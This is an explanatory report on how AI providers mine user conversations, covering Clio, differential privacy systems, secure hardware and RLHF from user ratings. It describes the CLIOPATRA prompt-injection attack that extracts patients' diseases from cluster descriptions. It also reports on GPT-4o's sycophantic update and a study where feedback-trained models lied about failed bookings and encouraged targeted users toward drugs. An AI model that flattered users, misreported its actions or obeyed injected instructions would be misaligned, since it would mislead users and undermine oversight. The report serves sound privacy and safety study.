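To test privacy, Anthropic had a model rate 5,000 real conversations for private information at three stages. The model found some in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The instruction to leave private details out of the summaries therefore removed most of them, but not all. Anthropic also tested the rating model on 1,237 descriptions, about half of them with fictional private details added, and it rated 98% of them correctly.

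These results are good evidence that Clio rarely leaks private information by accident. Anthropic did not test what would happen if somebody tried to cause a leak, though it did warn that several layers might fail on the same information.

Clio was also cheap to run. Anthropic estimated that it cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, of which $45 was for the small model that processes them, but this assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. At the same prices, summarising an agent's trajectory of 100,000 tokens would cost more than 50 times as much as summarising a conversation of that average length.

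### How Anthropic uses Clio to find abuse

Anthropic removes some of the privacy protections when it uses Clio for safety. These runs keep small clusters, skip the final privacy check and can link results to individual accounts, so the company can act against people who break its rules. Only a few authorised staff can see the results.

Clio exposed the spam network by grouping many accounts' requests for search keywords on the same topic into one large cluster. It also helped Anthropic find accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. Clio groups requests by meaning, so it found some requests that a search for matching text would have missed.

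The company also ran Clio when it expected new risks, such as after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer. Before that year's US elections, it searched conversations about politics and removed some accounts. Most of the activity it stopped was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

Clio can also reveal mistakes in a company's other monitors. Anthropic had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often the existing safety classifiers had flagged conversations in it. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but clusters where they differed could point to mistakes by the classifiers.

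For example, the classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain so much personal information. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, although they matched people's ratings imperfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.84 on a sample of 200 conversations.

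Most of these examples concern misuse. Clio can also group conversations by what the model did but, like Hodoscope, it is likely to miss one-off failures.

Clio's findings can influence training without the conversations becoming training data. Anthropic staff quoted by the programmer Simon Willison wanted Claude to refuse fewer harmless requests. They looked at the topics Clio had found, then hired people to write new examples on them and generated others with AI.

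### When can a person read a conversation?

If a cluster from a safety run looks suspicious, authorised members of Anthropic's Trust and Safety team can read the conversations in it. Anthropic does not close accounts automatically because of a cluster, so somebody has to check. Anthropic tells users that the team may also review any other conversation flagged for breaking the usage policy.

The rules for research are stricter. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that employees have no access to raw conversations when they use Clio to study how people use its products. An exception was made in 2024 to check the tool itself. People read 200 real conversations, without the account details, and judged that Clio had summarised 96% of them accurately. Half were a random sample, and the company's safety tools had flagged the other half.

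OpenAI says authorised employees and outside contractors can read users' content to investigate abuse or a security incident. *Who can see my ChatGPT conversations*, a guide from the mobile phone company Cape, lists three other reasons: helping with account problems, handling legal matters, and improving models if the user has allowed it. OpenAI may also send selected content to contractors who label data.

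If a ChatGPT user seems to be planning to harm other people, OpenAI sends the conversation to a small team of reviewers who can ban the account, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. If the reviewers see an imminent threat, OpenAI may refer the case to the police.

### Can the descriptions leak private details?

One way to test for leaks is to plant fake secrets in conversations and check whether they appear in the output of the analysis. Mehta (2026) did this in *CanaryBench* with 3,000 invented conversations, 60% of which contained planted text such as a fake email address or phone number. A program clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples from it.

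Of the 52 clusters that contained planted secrets, 50 leaked at least one, but only 51 of the 1,835 secrets (2.8%) leaked. Nearly every cluster leaked about one of the many secrets it contained. A reader browsing the descriptions would therefore see private details in almost all of them, but any one user would have a fairly small chance of exposure.

Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and automatically removed text that looked like an email address, phone number or planted secret. Nothing leaked, partly because the filter was designed to recognise the planted secrets, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The experiment is also weak evidence about Clio, whose models are instructed to summarise conversations without identifying details. The experiment's main lesson is that a company should not quote users in its cluster descriptions.

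Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested Clio's design much more directly. They built their own copy of the system and attacked it, without using Anthropic's servers or real users' medical data. For each test, they added an invented medical conversation to 1,000 chats from WildChat and tried to work out the imaginary patient's disease.

The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, as a colleague or acquaintance might. The attacker also knows which diseases are possible, which models the system uses and the minimum cluster size, and can open fake accounts and see the cluster descriptions. If the company keeps the descriptions internal, the assumption that the attacker can see them holds only if a curious employee helps.

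The attacker sends conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster. The attacker's conversations also contain hidden instructions to the models that process them, a technique known as prompt injection. If the injection works, the cluster description includes the target's medical history.

Annamalai and colleagues tried this on 100 targets with each of four model families. In the table, a confident answer is one that the attacker read from a description instead of guessing.

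| Models running the copy of Clio | Targets with a confident answer | Share of confident answers that were correct | Targets identified correctly if the attacker always answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% | 81% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% | 42% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% | 39% |

For comparison, a language model that saw only the age, gender and symptom guessed the disease correctly for 22% of targets. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen models, which Anthropic does not use in Clio. The figure for Claude models is much lower, but an attacker who knows which answers are reliable can still do a lot of harm.

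The attack becomes harder as the number of conversations grows. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets with a confident answer fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The 2% figure represents two people out of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7%. Anthropic usually analyses more than 100,000 conversations, and it analysed a million in its 2024 study of how people use Claude.

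Annamalai and colleagues also extracted secret keys for online services from 56 of 100 invented programming conversations. However, the user in each conversation asked Claude to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the key more likely to be included in the first summary.

### Why did four layers fail together?

If four filters each missed 10% of leaks and their mistakes were independent, only one leak in 10,000 would get past all four. But an attacker can design one piece of text to defeat several filters at once, so this estimate is far too low.

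Some private information got through Clio's first layer even without an attack. In the invented medical conversations, Claude 3 Haiku's summaries mentioned the disease 49% of the time and the patient's age 22% of the time. The instruction to remove identifying details names examples such as addresses and phone numbers, and a model may not treat a disease as identifying.

Fake accounts can also weaken the protection given by the minimum cluster size, which is meant to hide each person among many others. If most of the accounts in a cluster are fake, the description may reveal something about a single real person. The model that writes the description cannot distinguish real accounts from fake ones, and it may follow the attacker's instructions.

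The final check did not help either. Annamalai and colleagues collected 163 descriptions from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease, and the checking model flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the best possible score because they contained no names and because age and gender are common information. That reasoning holds for a reader who knows nothing about the patient, but an attacker who already knows the patient's age and symptoms can use the same description to learn the disease.

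This also explains how the check could do so well in Anthropic's own tests. Those tests measured whether a description contained private information, while the attack relies on what the reader already knows.

### The 2026 pilot and privacy audit

Anthropic has since let outsiders use the system. In a pilot programme, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). All the conversations came from consumer accounts. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude app, and METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

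Researchers at Stanford and METR wrote the questions, but Anthropic ran the analysis and gave them only the results. Stanford found that more than half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster before sharing it. They altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study, including those that described ways around Claude's safeguards. They also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they strongly suspected that its wording had produced misleading descriptions.

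Such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can compare the descriptions with the conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the originals. But people use WildChat more casually than Claude, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

The problem is particularly serious for studies of unintended behaviour. If researchers ask Claude what it did wrong in each conversation, it will find something, even when it behaved well. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of agreement with a user being described as "uncritical sycophancy". It recommends giving Claude a "nothing notable" option, and measuring how common a behaviour is with fixed categories instead of free-text clusters.

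The appendix also warns that the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to conversation topics. Anthropic did not test how accurately Clio judges Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. Clusters can also change when Anthropic repeats the same analysis, so a behaviour may seem to become more common just because Clio has grouped the conversations differently.

Before publishing the clusters, Anthropic gave them to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people used the project, but it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

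The audit is reassuring about those clusters. However, the Imperial team worked from finished results and did not plant conversations beforehand, so it did not test the kind of attack that Annamalai and colleagues used.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely difficult. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to send the fake conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The conversations would also have to be picked at random from a huge amount of traffic, form a large enough cluster, and pass both automated and human review.

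Annamalai and colleagues argue that a privacy system must protect unusual users as well as average ones, and that its designers must consider prompt injection. By that standard, the audit omits an important test. Their experiments also cast doubt on two of Anthropic's defences. An attacker can respond to random sampling by sending more conversations, and a disguised version of the attack produced descriptions that looked harmless to reviewers. In a test with Claude models, 1,000 other conversations and five known symptoms, the disguised attack gave a confident answer for 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the original.

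Sending more fake conversations also makes the target's summary less likely to be read, because the model that describes a cluster reads only 50 of its summaries. With 1,000 fake conversations among 100,000 real ones, the fakes joined the right cluster for 9% of targets. The target's summary would then have about a 5% chance of being among the 50, so the attack could succeed for at most about one target in 220. Anthropic is probably right that few people are at risk, but on a large service even a small share could be many users.

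It also matters who can see the results. In *Research highlight*, a post on a privacy consultant's blog, Ted criticises Anthropic for calling the design private without analysing deliberate attacks. Ted adds that stronger protection may not have been necessary if the results stayed inside the company. That reasoning does not apply to the pilot, because Anthropic published its clusters for anyone to download.

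### OpenAI's fixed categories

OpenAI takes a different approach for Signals, its regularly updated statistics on how people use ChatGPT. It first removes personal information from the messages, then uses classifiers to sort the messages into categories. OpenAI says its researchers see the classifiers' results but not the messages. In April 2026, the company also introduced Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal details in text. OpenAI says the model is small enough to run on a user's own device, so the unfiltered text doesn't have to leave the device.

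Fixed categories make it much harder to leak a secret. If a classifier can label Maria's conversation only as "personal writing", no hidden instruction can make it mention her husband's stroke. But a fixed list cannot reveal anything unexpected, and finding unexpected things was one of the main reasons for building Clio.

Annamalai and colleagues think OpenAI's approach could still be vulnerable. In the version they describe, five classifiers choose from up to 333 labels each, and OpenAI publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. An unusual combination of labels might identify someone, and an attacker could use fake accounts to help a rare category reach 100 users. They have not tried either attack on OpenAI's system.

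Some research needs the text itself. For example, a provider cannot replay an old conversation through a new model if it has only a label or a cluster description. Removing names from the text helps, but if a user runs the only bakery in a small town, her neighbours might still recognise her from the other details.

Annamalai and colleagues found that Urania, a system from Google, protected people better. Urania uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result, and it made the attacker's answers less reliable. One of the three researchers works at Google.

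## What would a mathematical guarantee of privacy cost?

Clio relies on language models to leave out private details, and Annamalai and colleagues found that hidden instructions can defeat this safeguard. With differential privacy, a company adds random noise to its results. The amount of noise limits what anyone can learn from the results about one person, whatever else they already know, and this limit does not depend on how well a model follows instructions.

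### What the guarantee promises

Take two sets of records, D and D′, that are identical except that one has an extra record. An analysis M is differentially private if this holds for every set E of possible results, whichever of the two sets has the extra record:

Pr[M(D) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in E] + δ

Adding or removing one record can make a result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ (delta) for rare exceptions. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, about 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10. Researchers often set δ to around one in a million.

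The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If each conversation is a record, the guarantee is weaker for people who have many conversations. Someone with ten conversations, each protected at ε = 1, has a total ε of 10. If a record is everything one user has written, the guarantee covers all of it together, but it usually requires more noise.

Suppose a company wants to publish the number of users who lost files because of an agent's mistake. One user can change this count by at most 1, so the company can achieve ε = 1 by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, in which a value x has density ½e^(−|x|). This noise is between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time. If 1,000 users lost files, the published figure will probably be between 997 and 1,003, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose.

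The published figure will be 1 or more half the time if only one user lost files, and about 18% of the time if nobody did. The first probability is 2.7 times the second, which is the largest ratio that ε = 1 allows. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely could never become more than 73% sure of either, so readers cannot reliably tell from the figure whether one user was affected or none.

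### How Urania works

The company in this example already knows what to count. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, wanted the same guarantee for a system that discovers topics and describes them in words, as Clio does. Their system, built at Google, works as follows:

1. As in Clio, models summarise each conversation and turn the summary into a vector.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the cluster centres. The system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.
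3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters that appear too small.
4. A language model reads the summaries of a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each from a list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones.
5. A language model writes a title and a short description of the cluster from those keywords alone.

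The keyword list could reveal something private, so Liu and colleagues either built it from public conversations or included only keywords whose noisy counts passed a threshold. With five keywords per conversation, ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, their formula gives a threshold of 66 conversations. A word from only one conversation would almost never get onto the list.

The last step needs no noise of its own, because the model that writes the description sees only the keywords. Adding or removing a conversation can change the probability of any set of keywords only within the limit, so the same limit applies to any text written from them. This property, called post-processing, makes the design resistant to prompt injection. A hidden instruction might change the keywords chosen for the conversation that contains it, but it never reaches the model that writes the description. An attacker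 can't use fake accounts to get around the limit either, because the limit holds whatever the other conversations contain.

Each step that draws on the conversations uses some of the privacy budget, and the amounts add up (Knop and Liu, 2025, *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*). In Urania, the clustering, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts all use some of the budget, as does the keyword list if it comes from private conversations.

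### How much detail did Urania lose?

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. They compared it with a simplified copy of Clio that had no mathematical guarantee. The table shows how many of the copy's topics Urania also found, with the budgets for all four parts added together.

| Total ε | Topics also found by Urania |
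|---|---|
| No limit | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

Even the strictest of these settings gives a fairly weak guarantee, since a total ε of 5 allows one conversation to make a result up to about 148 times as likely. Most of the damage seems to come from the clustering. As the privacy budget shrank, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and some centres were so far from the data that they had no conversations assigned to them.

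A language model acting as judge chose Urania's summaries over the copy's in 62% to 70% of comparisons. But both systems' summaries scored poorly, averaging below 1.4 out of 5 when a model rated them separately. Urania filed one conversation, in which a user asked if the assistant spoke Russian, under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more likely to notice such mistakes.

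They also simulated an attack. Each run used about 100 invented conversations, and half of the 200 runs included a sensitive conversation about health. The attacker tried to tell from the summaries whether that conversation was included. The attack's AUROC was 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the copy. Knop and Liu present this as evidence of significantly stronger protection, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size in 200 runs. The test also used ε = 21, at which the formal limit is a factor of more than a billion. The attack by Annamalai and colleagues, which was less reliable against Urania than against Clio's design, is better evidence.

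### Can newer systems keep more detail?

The noise needed for a given ε does not grow with the number of conversations, so it distorts results less for large companies, which have more data. Analysing only a random sample also strengthens the guarantee, because any particular conversation probably isn't in it.

In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. They kept the total ε at or below 0.04, so including one conversation could make any result at most about 4% more likely. Even for someone with 25 conversations in the data, the total ε would be at most 1. They still obtained about 800 clusters, after discarding any with fewer than 50 conversations.

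In return, they gave up the ability to check the classifications against the original conversations, so they treat the results as rough indications. They analysed what people asked for, not the images Gemini produced. Their study therefore shows that a strong guarantee is practical for finding common uses, but provides little evidence about finding a model's mistakes.

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) uses keyword counts instead of private clustering. The system adds noise to the counts, and a language model proposes topics from the most common keywords. The system then sorts the conversations into those topics and repeats the process within each one. With a small privacy budget, fewer keywords remain and the topics become more general, whereas Urania's clusters become partly random.

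The researchers tested both systems on public collections of short texts, such as banking queries and news articles. CALLIOPE's descriptions made it much easier for a grader to match texts to their topics, even though Urania had twice the privacy budget. On a collection of about a million texts, CALLIOPE cost about $175 to run and Urania about $40, because CALLIOPE's language model processes each text several times.

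Analysts who know their questions beforehand can keep more detail. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn the questions into the columns of a table, then sorts conversations into categories for each column. It publishes a table of invented rows with similar statistics. A model answered 53% to 63% of specific questions about WildChat correctly using only SHIP's output, compared with 6% to 7% using only Urania's. SHIP did best at ε = 1, the strictest setting tested, which suggests that privacy noise was not its main source of error.

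The comparison favours SHIP, which, unlike Urania, was designed to answer this kind of question. SHIP also failed to recover long sequences of topics within a conversation, because most complete sequences were too rare. This could be a serious weakness when monitoring AI agents, whose misbehaviour may be an unusual sequence of ordinary steps.

### Who can see the text during the analysis?

Differential privacy limits what the results reveal, but an employee or intruder might still read the conversations before the system adds noise. Secure hardware is meant to prevent this by processing the data in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator cannot read. The hardware can also prove to outsiders which program is running.

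*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google uses such hardware to analyse data from phones. A phone encrypts the data and specifies which programs may process it. A key service, which also runs in secure hardware, releases the decryption key only to those programs. A small language model then classifies the text, and only noisy totals leave the protected environment. The code is open source, and a public log lists the approved programs.

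Google uses the system in Recorder, a transcription app for Pixel phones, with data from users who have agreed to help improve the app. The developers can ask the model what a recording is about, or whether the app's AI summary of it is accurate, so the method could measure unintended behaviour as well as usage. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) reports that the system produced one set of topic statistics at ε = 1 per user. But Cheu and colleagues explain that the system treats each upload as a separate record. The guarantee therefore covers a whole user only if the app's upload schedule is designed for that.

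The hardware protects against curious staff and a dishonest operator, as long as the operator is not colluding with the chip's manufacturer. It does not fully protect against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as a program's timing or the length of encrypted data. It is also slow. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Google's production system runs only on ordinary processors, uses a model with 4 billion parameters and handles up to about 100,000 inputs per batch. Google is working on support for faster chips. The graders that look for subtle misbehaviour are usually much stronger models than the one in Google's system.

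Another option is to analyse content on the phone itself, so that it never leaves the device. Android's SafetyCore supports safety features that check for unwanted content this way. Google still wants to know how well the classifiers work, and *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a way to measure this. Phones send encrypted numbers, which a server adds together without decrypting them. Small groups of phones then help the server decrypt the total, with noise added. This also takes place in secure hardware, but if the hardware fails, the encryption still protects each phone's data. The method supports fewer kinds of analysis than a language model that can read the text.

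On-device analysis is less useful for services like ChatGPT and Claude, because the conversation has to reach the company's servers before the model can answer. To protect it there, the company would have to run the model itself in secure hardware. Google has built a cloud system for this, Private AI Compute, and says administrators cannot access the workloads running on it.

### What about a failure that only one person saw?

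A guarantee that hides each person also hides a failure that has affected only one person. Suppose a company uses a differentially private analysis, with ε = 1 per user and δ = 0, to set an alarm that goes off in 1 in 1,000 reports when nobody has been affected. If one person has been affected, the chance of an alarm is at most 2.7 in 1,000. Better software cannot raise this limit, because an alarm that reliably detected a failure affecting one person would break the guarantee. With the Laplace count described earlier, about nine people would have to be affected for the alarm to have a 95% chance of going off.

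The company also has to know what it is looking for to make that count. In a topic search like Tucker-Ray and colleagues', a failure would need to appear in at least 50 of 2.1 million conversations, or about 2.4 per 100,000, to form a cluster. A failure in one conversation per 100,000 would appear only about 21 times, and the system would discard it however serious it was. Each follow-up question also uses more of the privacy budget, so 20 questions about the same data at ε = 1 each would use a total of 20.

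Researchers recognised this conflict before chatbots were widely used. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls finding unusual records and protecting privacy "intrinsically conflicting tasks", and proposes publishing statistics about unusual records without identifying them. *PCOR* (2021) releases an unusual record while protecting everyone else in the data. *DPOAD* (2022) limits the guarantee to a chosen share of the data. These compromises could help a company notice that something is wrong, but investigating a particular person's case still reduces that person's privacy.

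A provider could instead separate the two tasks, with many analysts using differentially private statistics to study common behaviour and a few authorised people reviewing individual conversations that a monitor has flagged. Anthropic makes a similar division by running Clio separately for safety, though without differential privacy.

This works fairly well for known failures, because a grader can flag a single case and a reviewer can read it. But the mathematical guarantee then covers only the statistics. People whose conversations are flagged have to rely on the company's access rules, and a company that advertises differential privacy should make that clear.

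The division works less well for failures that nobody has anticipated. A single case does not show up in the statistics, and no grader has been written to look for it. The company can write one once the failure has occurred in enough conversations to appear in the statistics, but reaching that number takes time. Suppose the failure occurs once in 10 million turns on a service that handles 100 million turns a day. Even if the company analysed all its traffic, the failure would take about a week to reach the 66 conversations in the keyword example.

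To find such a failure sooner, the company would have to search individual conversations for anything unusual. That search would mostly expose people with unusual problems or ways of writing, who are also the easiest to identify.

Secure hardware can make the division impossible. In Google's system for Recorder, nobody can open an individual recording, even after a serious failure. A provider could approve a program that releases flagged cases to reviewers, and users could see from the public log that the program exists. But the provider would have to approve it before collecting the data, because the programs permitted to process an upload are set on the phone when the upload is sent.

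## How are users' reactions fed back into training, and what has gone wrong?

Companies search conversations for failures and also use them to train new models. Users' reactions are attractive training data because they cost almost nothing and come from the people the product is for. But people often like flattery, so a model that learns from their approval may learn to flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users so noticeably.

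### How RLHF works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that score well on a learned estimate of what people prefer. The developer starts with a model that has already studied examples of good responses, then takes three steps:

1. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The developer fits a reward model to these choices. This second model reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score.
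3. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The second step usually relies on a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If responses A and B have the same score, the probability that a person chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is 1 point higher and 88% if it is 2 points higher. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

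A reward model is unreliable on responses very different from those people compared, so the third step also limits how far the language model can move from its starting point. Training tries to maximise:

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence measures how much two models' probabilities differ. A higher β (beta) lets training change the model more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the exact solution, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability × e^(β × reward).

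Suppose a model gives an accurate response 80% of the time and a flattering one 20% of the time, and the reward for the flattering one is just 0.02 higher. If β is 100, training multiplies the odds of the flattering response by e², or about 7.4, which raises its share from 20% to 65%.

### Where users' reactions come in

Developers can take prompts for RLHF from real conversations and have someone other than the users judge the responses. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta filters a sample of users' conversations for privacy and safety, then has trained annotators compare possible next responses.

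A company can also use the reactions themselves as the reward. Because users normally see only one response, there is no pair to compare, so the developer trains a model to predict whether a response will get a particular reaction. Nie and colleagues tried this with five signals: a heart, a thumbs up, a thumbs down, a written comment, and whether the user replied within 10 minutes. The last signal counts against the model when a user leaves the conversation, even if they left because the answer was all they needed.

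Users of coding tools react to a suggestion by accepting, rejecting or editing it. These reactions are much more common than ratings, since programmers have to do something with the code anyway.

Users' reactions also influence which models a company releases. In an A/B test, the company gives a new model to some randomly chosen users and the old model to others, then compares ratings or usage. A company that repeatedly keeps the version that scores better is selecting for whatever the test measures, even though the test doesn't change either model.

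Engineers can use comments less directly. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker from the coding company Cursor said the company sorts users' ratings and comments by the weakness they reveal, so that later versions can address it.

### Who leaves ratings?

Very few people rate responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that only about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart. Hearts were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people were bonding with the AI. Users often gave one as a friendly way to end a chat. A model trained on hearts therefore learns mostly from warm conversations and much less from practical requests, such as those for a spreadsheet formula.

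Users also rarely give hearts to refusals, even when the model was right to refuse. Meta's reward model learned to penalise some of these refusals, and filtering the training data made little difference.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were linked to whether people kept using the chatbot. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy chatbots may be more likely both to use hearts and to keep chatting.

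Ratings are also biased because users rate answers to their own questions, and someone with a false belief may prefer a response that affirms it. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training on such ratings produces more flattery than training on ratings from people who didn't write the prompt, but they have not tested this.

Researchers tested whether public reward models favour agreement. In each prompt, the user either suggested a wrong answer to a factual question or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, the reward models scored 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The researchers then generated several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Generating more responses made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the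 others, so optimisation strengthened whichever preference the reward model already had.

### How much weight is too much?

Most developers combine several rewards. Suppose one measures quality and another predicts users' approval:

total reward = quality + w × approval

An accurate response scores 0.70 on quality and 0.60 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.62 and 0.80. Which response has the higher overall score depends on the weight w.

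| Weight on approval (w) | Accurate response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Training increases the flattering response's share once the weight is above 0.4. If that share starts at 20% and β is 100, as before, training reduces it to about 3% at a weight of 0.3 but raises it to 65% at a weight of 0.5.

A developer can also cross the threshold without changing the weight on approval. If other changes reduce the weight on quality from 1 to 0.7, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.28, and an approval weight of 0.3 now exceeds it. OpenAI believes something similar happened to GPT-4o.

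### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times after launching it in May 2024. For each update, it tested many small changes separately and then combined them. In training, it rewarded responses for being correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users.

OpenAI meant the April update to make the model's personality more intuitive. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among them an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery under control.

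Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

- Its evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured flattery.
- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They didn't specifically report flattery, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

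OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include this work. The company had to choose between the positive numbers and the testers' vague doubts, and it released the update.

OpenAI's A/B tests were a poor check because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used. A model that has learned to earn thumbs up by flattering people will look better in a test that counts thumbs up.

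The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early usage, internal signals and users' feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem.

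In that first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, published on 2 May, it gave a fuller explanation involving several changes. It also said that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

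OpenAI then promised to block releases over problems such as deception, hallucination or personality flaws, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding tests for flattery, planned an optional early testing phase for some updates, and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

### The 2024 experiment with simulated users

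Researchers had warned about this kind of training five months earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to simulate the users, and it was also the main model they trained. After each round of ratings, they trained the model to write more responses like those with a thumbs up and fewer like those with a thumbs down, then collected new ratings.

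The experiment covered four situations:

- A user tells a chatbot therapist that they want to do something harmful, such as take drugs.
- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error.
- A user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- A user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion.

The model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds, despite earlier safety training. It encouraged users to take drugs, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful actions and agreed with extreme political views.

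At first, every simulated user rewarded such responses. The researchers considered this unrealistic for the therapy conversations, so they repeated that part with a mixture of users. Most rewarded sound advice, while a small group rewarded encouragement of their harmful behaviour. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions originally hinted that these users were gullible, but the model still learned to target them when the researchers removed that hint.

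This is hard to monitor, because a reviewer would have to read about 50 random conversations, on average, to find one with a targeted user. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed little change even when every user rewarded harmful responses. When only 2% of users did, the scores were no different from the original model's.

Williams and colleagues also tried two safeguards. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk users out of making one, which is harder to detect.

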